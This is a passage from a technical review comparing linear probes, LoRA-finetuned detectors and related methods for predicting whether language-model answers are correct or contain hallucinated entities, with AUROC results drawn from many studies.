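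The LoRA detector trained on swapped answers scored about as well as the frozen probe, and much worse than the same detector trained on the real answers. LoRA therefore learned to check answers to some extent, whereas the probe may have learned little more than question difficulty. But the probe could also have reached a similar score by judging difficulty less well than LoRA and making up the difference by using the answer. One could test this by training the probe on swapped answers and seeing whether its score falls, but Kapoor and colleagues made the swap only for the LoRA detector.

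Another experiment, which trained classifiers on sentence embeddings, supports the same conclusion. Sentence embeddings are vectors that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. One classifier used embeddings from sBERT, an open model, and the other used embeddings from an OpenAI model. On open-ended questions, both predicted the correctness of answers from LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B about as well as the probe did. The embeddings contain nothing from the activations of the model that wrote the answer, so the probe's similar performance does not show that it detects an internal signal of truth.

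In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on activations from the end of the question, before the model had written anything, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on trivia predicted which questions a model would get right on several other knowledge datasets, and did so better than the model's stated confidence. Because such a probe estimates how difficult a question is for the model, it could be used to decide which questions to pass to a stronger model. Like P(IK), it could not be used to choose between two answers to the same question.

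Many studies don't separate the ability to detect correct answers from the ability to detect easy questions. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) looks at work that predicts the outcome of a model's reasoning from its activations, and finds that most positive results lack a control for problem difficulty. One solution is to give the detector both a right and a wrong answer to every question. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces how models acquire knowledge, trains its linear probes on such pairs. Since each question appears once with each label, difficulty alone cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

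### One model judging another's answers

Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B predicted which of LLaMA-2 7B's answers were correct with a higher AUROC than LLaMA-2 7B did itself, probably because Mistral is the stronger model and can detect some mistakes that LLaMA-2 cannot. This suggests that the detector doesn't work by finding information that only the answering model has about whether it is right. If it did, LLaMA-2 should have been better than Mistral at predicting which of its own answers were correct.

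*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports the same pattern in much larger models. It finetuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's MMLU answers were correct, and found that the predictor's strength mattered more than whether it had written the answer. A second test hid the answers so that the stronger model's knowledge would help less, and the models again showed little advantage in predicting their own correctness. Kadavath and colleagues had also found at most a small advantage for self-prediction, so the evidence for one is weak.

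This changes what a comparison between probes and finetuning measures. A finetuned detector can check the answer against all of the model's knowledge. A probe can use only what the model computed while processing the text, which contained no instruction to check the answer.

### Whether frozen features are really insufficient

The weak result on open-ended questions is little evidence about linear probes, because Kapoor and colleagues' probe was not linear. Their network follows the design of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, which can draw curved boundaries as well as flat ones, so a restriction to flat boundaries cannot have caused the gap. A linear probe on the same activations might generalise slightly better because it is simpler.

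The choice of layer is a more likely cause. Kapoor and colleagues used only the last layer, where Azaria and Mitchell's classifier had done clearly worse on Llama-2-7B than in the middle of the model. Azaria and Mitchell tested short factual statements, so the difference may be smaller for exam answers. Common practice has since changed. *LUMOS*, for example, trains a logistic regression probe at every layer and selects the one with the highest AUROC on held-out data.

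LoRA with a question and the frozen probe may also perform differently because only the LoRA input asks whether the answer is correct. LoRA with a classifier head gives a fairer comparison with the probe, since it changes the weights without adding a question. The study did not include a probe trained on frozen activations after the question. Self-classification comes closest, since the frozen model answers the same kind of question, but it involves no training on labelled answers. Later studies tested such a probe by adding a question to its input.

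Other work shows that frozen activations contain more information than this probe extracted, at least for multiple choice. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), linear probes picked the right option on MMLU and other tests more often than the models did. The probes' accuracy rose sharply after the middle layers. Separate probes predicted which option the model would choose, often with more than 90% accuracy, so activations can contain both the right answer and the model's wrong choice. But each probe was trained and tested on the same dataset, which is much easier than training on 16 other datasets and testing on MMLU.

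### The same recipe on newer models

Kapoor and colleagues' six models all date from 2023. In *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on four newer models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They built their training data from the same 16 datasets in the same way. They also used LoRA with a question and trained Azaria and Mitchell's network on a middle layer, an upper-middle layer and the last layer.

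The networks performed at about chance level. Across three layers, four models and three tests, every average AUROC was between 0.493 and 0.506. This looks like a problem with training rather than a lack of information in the activations. On open-ended questions, for example, the last-layer network for Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 29.7%. A detector that called every answer correct would have scored 30.1%, the share of that model's answers that were correct. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used one learning rate for all methods, which may not have suited these networks.

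Their own method, CCPS, also leaves the model unchanged, but it uses the activations differently:

1. Take the last-layer activation h that produced a token of the answer.
2. Find the direction d in which the probability of that token falls fastest.
3. Move the activation to h + εd, with ε = 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, and compute the model's output probabilities each time.
4. Summarise the original output and the changes in 75 numbers, and train a small network to predict from them whether the answer is correct.

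The idea is that changing a confident answer should take a larger perturbation. The network has only 9,542 trained parameters for multiple-choice questions, compared with about 4 million for LoRA on the smallest model. The table gives AUROC and calibration error on MMLU.

| Model | Multiple choice: LoRA with a question | Multiple choice: CCPS | Open-ended: LoRA with a question | Open-ended: CCPS |
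|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.628 / 10.7% | 0.771 / 6.5% | 0.709 / 8.8% | 0.693 / 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.648 / 12.1% | 0.816 / 6.3% | 0.693 / 9.4% | 0.666 / 6.7% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.565 / 8.2% | 0.833 / 5.8% | 0.682 / 10.8% | 0.714 / 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.516 / 45.2% | 0.828 / 6.3% | 0.563 / 22.9% | 0.664 / 8.7% |

CCPS was far ahead on multiple choice, but much of its lead may come from the probability of the chosen letter, which is one of its 75 numbers. The study does not report how well that probability would do alone. Results for a third method, LitCab, support this explanation. LitCab adjusts the model's output probabilities with a trained layer and uses the result as its confidence. It also beat LoRA on multiple choice for all four models, but it did worse than LoRA on open-ended questions for three of them.

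The open-ended results are a better test of frozen features. LoRA seems to have failed on Qwen2.5-32B, where its scores were poor in both formats. On the other three models, LoRA and CCPS were about equal, with average AUROCs of 0.695 and 0.691. CCPS's improvement over guessing was 92%, 86% and 118% of LoRA's on those models. Frozen activations can therefore support a detector about as good as this version of LoRA, even in the format where Kapoor and colleagues' probe fell short. However, CCPS isn't a linear probe, and it also relies on the model's output layer.

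The LoRA scores may also understate what finetuning can do. Khanmohammadi and colleagues applied LoRA only to the query and value matrices in attention, which Thinking Machines found worse than adapting the feedforward matrices. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also trained a second LoRA detector to answer the same yes-no question, but it scored only 0.498 to 0.548 on multiple choice. An undated forum post, *Do Language Models know what they know?*, describes a similar attempt with Microsoft's phi-4 and about 20,000 examples, with preliminary results not much better than the baselines. This method evidently does not work equally well on every model.

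More accurate models also give a detector fewer mistakes to learn from. Of the 18,650 multiple-choice training questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered 5,996 incorrectly and Qwen2.5-32B answered 2,926 incorrectly. Removing the options from MMLU lowers Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy from 82% to 49%. This provides more errors but changes their cause, because some questions ask "which of the following" is true and make little sense without the list. A detector can learn to label answers to those questions as wrong from the questions' wording alone.

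## Finding invented names, dates and citations in long answers

A page about a court case may name the right judge but invent the date, so it can't be marked right or wrong as a whole like an exam answer. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained detectors that score each token of a long answer as the model writes it. They gave a linear probe and a LoRA detector the same answers, layer and detection loss, which makes their comparison cleaner than Kapoor and colleagues' experiment with exam questions. On long answers, LoRA's AUROC was about 0.04 higher than the probe's. Whether that is a large advantage depends on how well a detector can do without training, which varies widely between long and short answers.

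### Labels from a model with web search

The detectors look for invented entities, such as names, places, dates, quantities and citations. A detector can flag an entity at once because it has a clear beginning and end in the text, whereas a claim may stretch over a whole sentence and make sense only at the end. An earlier dataset, *HalluEntity*, contains labels for entities in 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5.

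Obeso and colleagues collected answers full of entities using LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 factual prompts, and LongFact++, a set ten times as large that they built themselves. The new prompts cover specialised topics, famous people, landmark court cases and research literature with references. The researchers also asked the models for as many specific details as possible, which probably makes invented entities more common in these answers than in ordinary use.

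Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet read each answer, picked out the entities and searched the web for evidence. It labelled each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information", and the researchers counted both of the last two as hallucinated. A correct but obscure fact therefore counted as hallucinated if the search found nothing. Claude sometimes annotated text that was not in the answer, so the researchers discarded every entity they could not match to the original wording.

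A person who independently checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84%. In a larger test, the researchers had a model rephrase Wikipedia passages and insert 904 known errors into 100 texts. The labelling process caught 729 of the errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the correct entities it picked out. In all 175 missed cases, Claude had not picked out the false entity. Real answers are probably harder to check than Wikipedia passages.

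The test scores only the entities that Claude picked out, so an error it missed is left out, while a correct entity it wrongly flagged counts against any detector that judges it correctly. Suppose 20% of the entities labelled as hallucinated were really correct, and Claude's mistakes were random. A perfect detector would rank those entities no higher than other correct ones, so its AUROC would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. The best detectors scored slightly more than this on long answers, so either fewer than 20% of those labels were wrong, or Claude's mistakes followed a pattern that a detector can learn, such as flagging obscure facts.

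When Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 of the test answers, the AUROC rose from 0.910 to 0.923 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 0.933 to 0.941 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The results therefore don't depend much on which of the two Claude models does the labelling, although the two may make some of the same mistakes.

### Scoring an entity by its highest token

Both detectors compute a probability p = sigmoid(w·h + b) for every token. The activation h comes from a layer 95% of the way through the model, which is layer 76 of 80 in the larger Llama. The linear probe trains only w and b. The LoRA probe, as Obeso and colleagues call it, also trains LoRA matrices in all earlier layers.

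An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, because a mistake may appear in only some of them. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last digits may be wrong, and the activation at "born" cannot reveal a mistake that the model has not yet written. If the phrase's four tokens score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, the entity scores 0.8.

The loss for training combines a term for tokens with a term for entities:

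L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ aᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ over the tokens i in s).

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual logistic regression loss. In the first sum, yᵢ is 1 for each token in a hallucinated entity and 0 for every other token. The weight aᵢ is 10 inside a labelled entity and 1 elsewhere, because most tokens lie outside entities and would otherwise dominate the loss. The second sum compares each entity's label yₛ with the highest score among its tokens.

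During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the detector learns first from every token and later only from the highest-scoring token in each entity. If "born in 2002" is hallucinated, the four scores above give an average token loss of 1.61, mostly because "born in" scores low. The entity loss is only 0.22 because it depends only on the highest score. If the date is correct, the entity loss is 1.61, and training lowers the highest score.

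Taking the maximum tends to give longer entities higher scores, because they have more tokens that could score highly. Half of the entities have five tokens or fewer, but one in ten has 13 or more. Claude often marked a longer stretch of text when the parts were real but the relationship between them was false, such as a real person's membership of a real academy they never belonged to. Length could therefore help a detector a little. Two of the simple methods in the comparison also use the maximum, so this length effect is unlikely to explain why the probes beat them.

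### How much better LoRA did

The training set contained about 22,000 long answers and 3,000 short ones from five models. Obeso and colleagues tested the two Llama models on LongFact and on three other datasets:

- HealthBench has medical questions that call for long answers. None of them were in the training data.
- TriviaQA has short trivia questions, and the detectors also trained on questions of this kind.
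- MATH has mathematics problems. It was not in the training data either, and because its answers have no entities to label, the highest token score in the whole answer serves as the answer's score.

Three methods needed no training: perplexity, which is high when the model gave its chosen token a low probability; the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities; and semantic entropy. The researchers computed semantic entropy for a long answer by cutting the text just before an entity, sampling ten continuations and measuring how much they differed in meaning. The table gives AUROC and recall at a 10% false positive rate. For each case, it includes the untrained method with the highest AUROC.

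| Test and model | Best untrained method | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.760 / 36% (perplexity) | 0.854 / 59% | 0.894 / 68% |
| LongFact, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.714 / 39% (semantic entropy) | 0.867 / 65% | 0.905 / 72% |
| HealthBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.665 / 25% (entropy) | 0.856 / 58% | 0.896 / 68% |
| HealthBench, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.647 / 24% (entropy) | 0.873 / 65% | 0.906 / 71% |
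| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.938 / 86% (entropy) | 0.918 / 76% | 0.965 / 91% |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.842 / 55% (entropy) | 0.948 / 86% | 0.983 / 95% |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.852 / 58% (semantic entropy) | 0.845 / 57% | 0.885 / 69% |
| MATH, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 / 40% (semantic entropy) | 0.864 / 69% | 0.875 / 65% |

LoRA had the higher AUROC in every row. The researchers also trained detectors for Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B on only 2,000 long answers each, and LoRA's AUROC was 0.04 to 0.06 higher on LongFact.

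LoRA's lead over the linear probe was no larger on HealthBench than on LongFact, although the medical questions were new to both detectors. This is evidence against Kapoor and colleagues' conclusion that frozen features are typically insufficient for detectors that generalise well. It isn't decisive, because Claude labelled the answers in both tests, and a probe that had learned patterns in Claude's labelling would do well on both.

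The linear probe had the higher recall in only one case, MATH with the 70-billion-parameter model, at 0.688 against 0.648. This difference may well be due to chance, because the test has 500 problems, and if the model got a quarter of them wrong, four percentage points of recall would amount to only five answers.

Choosing layer 76 may have favoured LoRA, which can change earlier layers so that useful information reaches that one. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) found in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* that probes for short answers worked best about halfway through three small models. A linear probe at a middle layer might therefore have narrowed the gap. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that nonlinear probes beat linear ones on similar long answers.

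Obeso and colleagues tested self-classification by asking the model whether a sentence in its own answer contained a hallucination. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Using LoRA to train the models to answer this question barely helped, even though a similar method was the best detector in Kapoor and colleagues' study. Obeso and colleagues had chosen the question's wording before they finetuned the models, and they suggest that choosing it with finetuning in mind might have worked better. Still, training a model to say whether a sentence is false can be much less effective than training its activations for a probe.

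### How the floor changes the gap recovered

With the LoRA probe as the reference, the gap recovered shows how much of LoRA's advantage the linear probe provides. On LongFact with the 70-billion-parameter model, the best untrained method is semantic entropy, so the calculation is

(0.8667 − 0.7138) / (0.9048 − 0.7138) = 0.1529 / 0.1910 = 80%.

A linear probe thus provides most of what LoRA adds to the best untrained method. On TriviaQA with the 8-billion-parameter model, the best untrained method is token entropy, and the result is very different:

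(0.9179 − 0.9382) / (0.9651 − 0.9382) = −0.0203 / 0.0269 = −75%.

The −75% figure is negative because the probe did worse than entropy, which needs no labels. It is large because LoRA beat entropy by only 0.027. The linear probe was below LoRA by similar amounts on both datasets, 0.047 on TriviaQA and 0.038 on LongFact, so most of the difference between 80% and −75% comes from the entropy baseline.

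The next table gives the same calculation for all eight cases, first with the best untrained method as the floor and then with guessing (an AUROC of 0.5) as the floor.

| Test and model | Gap recovered, floor is best untrained method | Gap recovered, floor is guessing |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, 8B | 70% | 90% |
| LongFact, 70B | 80% | 91% |
| HealthBench, 8B | 83% | 90% |
| HealthBench, 70B | 87% | 92% |
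| TriviaQA, 8B | −75% | 90% |
| TriviaQA, 70B | 76% | 93% |
| MATH, 8B | −22% | 90% |
| MATH, 70B | 87% | 97% |

When random guessing is the baseline, the linear probe looks almost as good as LoRA everywhere, and the two cases where an untrained method beat the probe no longer stand out. Using a weaker untrained method as the baseline has a similar effect. On TriviaQA with the smaller model, switching the baseline from entropy to perplexity changes the share of the gap between the baseline and LoRA that the probe recovers from −75% to 25%.

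Published percentages often measure performance relative to guessing. Bhandari and colleagues, for example, compressed the activations of a small Gemma model to 64 numbers and retrained their nonlinear probe. Its AUROC fell from 0.759 to 0.719, which they report as retaining 85% of its advantage over guessing (an AUROC of 0.5). This is a reasonable way to measure how much signal survives compression, but someone deciding whether to train a probe needs to compare it with the best method that requires no training.

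Entropy's high score on TriviaQA is partly due to how the researchers chose the questions. They sampled five answers to each question and kept the question only if all five were right or all five were wrong. The correct answers in the test are therefore ones the model gives reliably, and it tends to have low entropy when it writes them. Entropy would probably do worse if the test included questions the model gets right only some of the time.

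*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026), which didn't use this selection, also found that a model's own probabilities can beat a linear probe on trivia. The study tested seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters on 500 TriviaQA questions. In the five models with at least 410 million parameters, the probability of the answer, adjusted for length, did better than the probe. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probability scored 0.752 and the probe 0.671. Because the 500 questions had to cover both training and testing, the probes had little to learn from. The study therefore can't tell us how good a well-trained probe would be, though it does show that untrained methods are a strong baseline for short answers.

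Long answers are harder for these methods. A model can complete a date or name in many ways and may be uncertain about the wording even when it has the facts. *HalluEntity* found that methods based on individual token probabilities flag too many entities as hallucinated.

### What LoRA does to the model's writing

A linear probe leaves the model's writing unchanged. LoRA changes the layers that produce the text, so training a LoRA hallucination detector also changes the answer if the same model writes it.

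Obeso and colleagues limited this effect by adding a penalty to the loss:

total loss = (1 − λ) × detection loss + λ × penalty.

The penalty is either the ordinary loss for predicting the next token or the KL divergence between the LoRA model's next-token probabilities and the original's. The researchers then measured the KL divergence on 750 user requests, tested both models on MMLU, and had GPT-4.1 compare their answers to difficult requests. A win rate of 50% means that GPT-4.1 had no overall preference. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

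| Detector | KL divergence | Win rate against the original | MMLU accuracy | AUROC on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, next-token penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, next-token penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.061 | 47.2% | 72.1% | 0.888 |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.894 |
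| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

Without a penalty, LoRA cut the model's MMLU accuracy by more than seven points. The main results use the next-token penalty at λ = 0.01, which did little to prevent this drop. The LoRA scores in the main comparison therefore come from a detector that would noticeably harm the model's answers if it ran inside the same model.

A strong KL penalty removed nearly all of the harm, lowered the AUROC by only 0.004, and kept 90% of LoRA's advantage over the linear probe. Preserving behaviour therefore weakened detection only slightly, at least for this model, and Obeso and colleagues recommend the KL penalty. The next-token penalty was less predictable, and increasing it sometimes made the output differ more from the original.

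With a weak penalty and the probe at the last layer, a few models became more cautious in ways that seemed useful. One gave a wrong name for a football referee and immediately added that it could not confirm the name. Another listed invented studies on collagen and arthritis, then wrote in the reference list that it could not find them. Obeso and colleagues presented these as anecdotes and did not measure how often such cases occurred.

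The detection scores come from answers that the original models wrote. In live use, the LoRA model would write its own answers, and the detector might perform differently on them, especially if the penalty is weak. The original model could instead write the answers and the LoRA model only read them, but every answer would then have to pass through a second model. A linear probe needs no second pass and adds almost no computation per token.

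### Transfer between long and short answers

Training a detector on trivia and using it on long text would be convenient, because short answers are much easier to label. Obeso and colleagues tried this with linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained only on TriviaQA scored about 0.10 lower on LongFact than probes trained on long answers, at every size of training set. Probes trained on long answers and tested on short ones lost less than 0.05.

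The comparison measures training data by the number of examples, but a long answer contains many more labels than a trivia answer, which provides only one. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) counted about 64 checkable claims per answer when Gemma-3-12B responded to this kind of prompt. The extra labels may explain some of the advantage of training on long answers. But adding more trivia did not close the gap, so the kind of text probably matters too. A probe trained on trivia is trained only on answers to direct questions, while the entities in a long answer appear in the middle of sentences and depend on earlier text.

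Training on long answers does not guarantee transfer to other tasks either. The probes did well on MATH, but *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) found that a probe trained on a different task was no better at spotting fabricated citations than a probe given no labels. A probe trained on citations worked well, scoring 0.895 on requests for obscure or non-existent sources, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier based on the estimated difficulty of the request scored 0.530. The citation probe was therefore detecting more than difficulty, which could explain much of the performance of probes on exam questions.

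### Detecting errors in another model's answers

Detectors transferred well between models. When one model's LoRA probe was run on another model's answers, its AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its score on its own model's answers. Probes on larger models did better, although they also had more trained parameters. All the probes detected errors more easily in smaller models' answers than in larger models' answers, perhaps because larger models' answers contain correct facts that a smaller detector cannot confirm.

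A LoRA probe on Mistral-Small-24B learned about as well from Llama-3.1-8B's labelled answers as from Mistral's own, with a difference of at most 0.02. Reusing labels saves money, since labelling an answer with Claude cost about $0.70. The result also fits the evidence from exam questions that a detector mainly uses what a model knows about the subject, not private information about how it produced the answer.

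Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, built a linear probe to detect a different kind of hallucination, statements that the supplied documents do not support. A frozen model processes the documents, the question and the finished answer, which always comes from another model, and logistic regression classifies the frozen model's average activation over the answer. The researchers trained the probe on 15,090 labelled answers and compared it with LettuceDetect, a finetuned text classifier, on 2,700 others.

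The best probe had an AUROC of 0.894, against 0.864 for LettuceDetect, the finetuned detector. But at the usual threshold of 0.5, LettuceDetect had the better F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, at 0.792 against 0.763. Averaging the two detectors' scores raised the AUROC to 0.924 and F1 to 0.820, so each caught some errors that the other missed. These results don't show that probing beats finetuning in general, because the probe used a model with 14 billion parameters, while LettuceDetect has 396 million.

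### Reliability in use

Obeso and colleagues consider their detectors too unreliable for deployment. At a false positive rate of 10%, even the LoRA probe misses more than a quarter of the hallucinated entities in LongFact answers. In an answer with 60 entities, six of them invented, the LoRA probe would catch 4.3 of the six on average and the linear probe 3.9, based on their detection rates for the 70-billion-parameter model. Each would also flag 5.4 of the 54 correct entities on average, so more than half of the warnings would be false.

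The researchers also tried using LoRA probes with the strong KL penalty to stop bad answers. They gave models short factual questions from SimpleQA and replaced the answer with "I don't know" whenever a probe scored a token above 0.5. Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted 76.1% of the questions and got 27.9% of those right. With it, the model attempted 19.1% and got 50.4% of those right.

For every 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95 (an 83% drop), but correct answers also fell from about 212 to 96 (a 55% drop). Obeso and colleagues regard this loss of correct answers as impractical for users who want answers to be helpful as well as accurate. A higher threshold would keep more correct answers, but also more wrong ones.

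A detector of invented entities can also miss false claims about real ones, such as a claim that a real scientist belonged to a real academy that never elected them. Claude labelled some of these errors by marking the whole phrase, but the method does not target them systematically. It also does not target faulty reasoning or answers that contradict a supplied document.

Detectors can look better on labelled entities than in live use. Prasad and colleagues trained more complex probes on frozen Gemma-3-12B activations, using LongFact++ prompts and labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. Their classifier reached an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out entities. In live use, the system also had to find the entities itself, and it read activations from a further-trained version of Gemma. At the threshold they used, 85% of its warnings were correct, but it caught only 56% of the hallucinations.

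## Improving the probe without training the model

On long answers, Obeso and colleagues' LoRA detector beat their linear probe by about 0.04 AUROC. Either the frozen model does not compute the information the detector needs, or its activations contain that information and the probe extracts it badly. Researchers can separate these causes by improving the detector without changing the model's weights. They have tried adding a question to the text, re-expressing the activations as more specific features, and replacing the linear probe with a small neural network.

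### Asking the question before probing

In prompted probing, the text given to the model includes a question about whether the answer is right, which ordinary probing leaves out. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, followed each passage with an instruction to judge it by replying "Yes" or "No". They then trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token, just before the model would reply. Kapoor and colleagues' comparison on exam questions did not include a prompted probe.

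The model was an older version of GPT-4o. To test the detection of wrong answers, Tillman and Mossing used SimpleQA, whose questions OpenAI selected to be hard for GPT-4o. They built the data in four steps:

1. Sample five answers to each question from the model whose activations they would probe.
2. Have a language model mark each answer against the answer key.
3. Keep a question only if all five answers were correct or all five were incorrect.
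4. Draw 10,000 question-answer pairs, half of them correct, from about 6,000 questions, and set aside about a fifth for testing, with no question in both parts.

The prompted probe did better than an ordinary last-token probe, but its lead shrank as the number of labelled training examples grew. On SimpleQA, both probes did substantially better than self-classification with a similar prompt, and adding up to 32 labelled examples to the prompt did not improve self-classification. The paper plots AUROC against the number of training examples but gives no table of scores, so the exact differences are not reported. Tillman and Mossing think they underestimated self-classification, because they put little effort into wording the prompt and did not let the model reason before replying.

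The third step makes the SimpleQA result harder to interpret. All the answers to a question have the same label, so question difficulty alone could give a probe a high score. The added question may help the model check its answer, or it may only make question difficulty easier to extract.

Prompted probing takes more compute than ordinary probing because the model has to process the finished answer again. When there are several things to monitor, putting the instruction after the passage limits the extra compute, since the model processes the passage only once for all the instructions. Stating the task before the passage as well improved the results only slightly.

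*Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (2024) had already proposed adding a text prompt about truthfulness to help detectors transfer between subjects. It argues that because a model learns to predict the next token, its activations contain much that is specific to the subject and irrelevant to truth. The prompt should make the relevant part more prominent. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluates a similar lie detector, which probes the model's reply to "Did you lie?".

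In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) replaced the worded instruction with a few trained vectors. They inserted these vectors among the input tokens, ran the frozen model, and trained the vectors together with a linear probe that reads a later activation. With M vectors of width d, the method trains Md + d + 1 numbers. For five vectors of width 4,096, that is 24,577 numbers, about six times as many as for a linear probe alone. The table gives AUROC for the ordinary linear probe and then for the probe with learned vectors. MedQA consists of medical exam questions.

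| Test | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.766 / 0.793 | 0.762 / 0.856 | 0.755 / 0.868 |
| GSM8K | 0.821 / 0.879 | 0.776 / 0.839 | 0.704 / 0.783 |
| MedQA | 0.514 / 0.519 | 0.700 / 0.734 | 0.737 / 0.838 |

The learned vectors helped in eight of the nine cases, and the gain on TriviaQA grew with the size of the model. A probe on a frozen model's ordinary activations therefore misses information that the same weights can produce when the input changes. But much of that information may be about the question. Mrykhin and Malykh found that in eight of nine cases, a probe using the learned vectors before the model answered still beat an ordinary probe applied after the answer.

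The method is less convenient than ordinary probing because training has to run the whole model repeatedly. This took about 85 minutes on one GPU for the 8-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA and 27 hours for the 32-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. The gains also transferred poorly to other datasets. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained on two datasets with Gemma 3 12B and tested on the third, the learned vectors raised AUROC from 0.549 to 0.625 on TriviaQA but lowered it from 0.568 to 0.516 on GSM8K.

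### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to reproduce an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions, called features, tend to have narrower meanings than single entries of the activation. Tillman and Mossing's dictionary had about 512,000 features, of which about 64 were active at a typical token. They trained it on 136 billion tokens of general text and 7.7 billion tokens of chat, without truth labels.

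To build a probe, Tillman and Mossing recorded each sparse autoencoder feature's highest value in the text. They kept the 1,000 features whose averages differed most between the two classes and fitted logistic regression to them. Taking the highest value helps because a useful feature may be active at only one token. If a feature has the value 3 at one token of a 60-token answer and 0 elsewhere, its average is 0.05, but its maximum is 3. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which uses such features to detect claims that retrieved documents do not support, gives a mathematical argument for taking the maximum. Tillman and Mossing's probes got worse when they took the maximum of the raw activations instead of the features.

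With plenty of labels, the sparse autoencoder probe did about as well as the prompted probe and better than an ordinary probe, but the prompted probe was generally ahead when labels were few. Combining the two added little. Tillman and Mossing reason that a prompt can make the model retrieve knowledge that its activations did not yet contain, whereas the maximum over features can only collect what is already there. Since the two probes can reach similar scores, they suggest that the extra knowledge may not matter much for monitoring. This argument is weaker on SimpleQA, where both probes could be using question difficulty as a shortcut.

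Other evidence on sparse autoencoders is mixed. Tillman and Mossing note that *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) rarely found that probes on sparse autoencoder features beat the best alternative. They tested transfer only on harassment and violence, and the features did worse than ordinary activations in two of four cases. However, *HalluSAE* (2026) reports that such features improve robustness when the subject changes. Because training a sparse autoencoder takes extra compute, these features make most sense for a model that already has one.

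### Linear against nonlinear probes

A small neural network computes intermediate values and passes them through a nonlinear function, so it can learn a curved boundary, unlike a linear probe. If the boundary between true and false answers were curved, a linear probe would miss part of the signal even though the model had computed it.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) found almost no difference between the linear probe and the neural network probe. It tested three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four datasets of 400 items each. The models read true and false answers from the datasets instead of writing their own. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer, first for the linear probe and then for the network.

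| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.914 / 0.914 | 0.904 / 0.908 | 0.915 / 0.925 |
| HaluEval (questions with a source text) | 0.998 / 0.998 | 0.998 / 0.998 | 0.997 / 0.998 |
| FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 0.955 / 0.953 | 0.960 / 0.959 | 0.921 / 0.927 |
| Simple generated facts | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.998 / 0.999 | 1.000 / 1.000 |

The largest difference is 0.010, but these tests were very unlikely to reveal a large one. Half of the scores are close to perfect, and each probe had only 280 training examples, too few for a network to learn much about a curved boundary. The generated set also draws its 200 true items from only 78 facts, so the training and test data almost certainly share facts.

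The network also has little advantage in other comparisons. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) tested three models in English, Hindi and Hinglish, a mixture of the two. The network was ahead in 10 of 18 comparisons, by at most 0.030. At worst, it scored 0.194 below the linear probe, for Mistral on Hinglish. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) found no gain from a network when probing for misconceptions.

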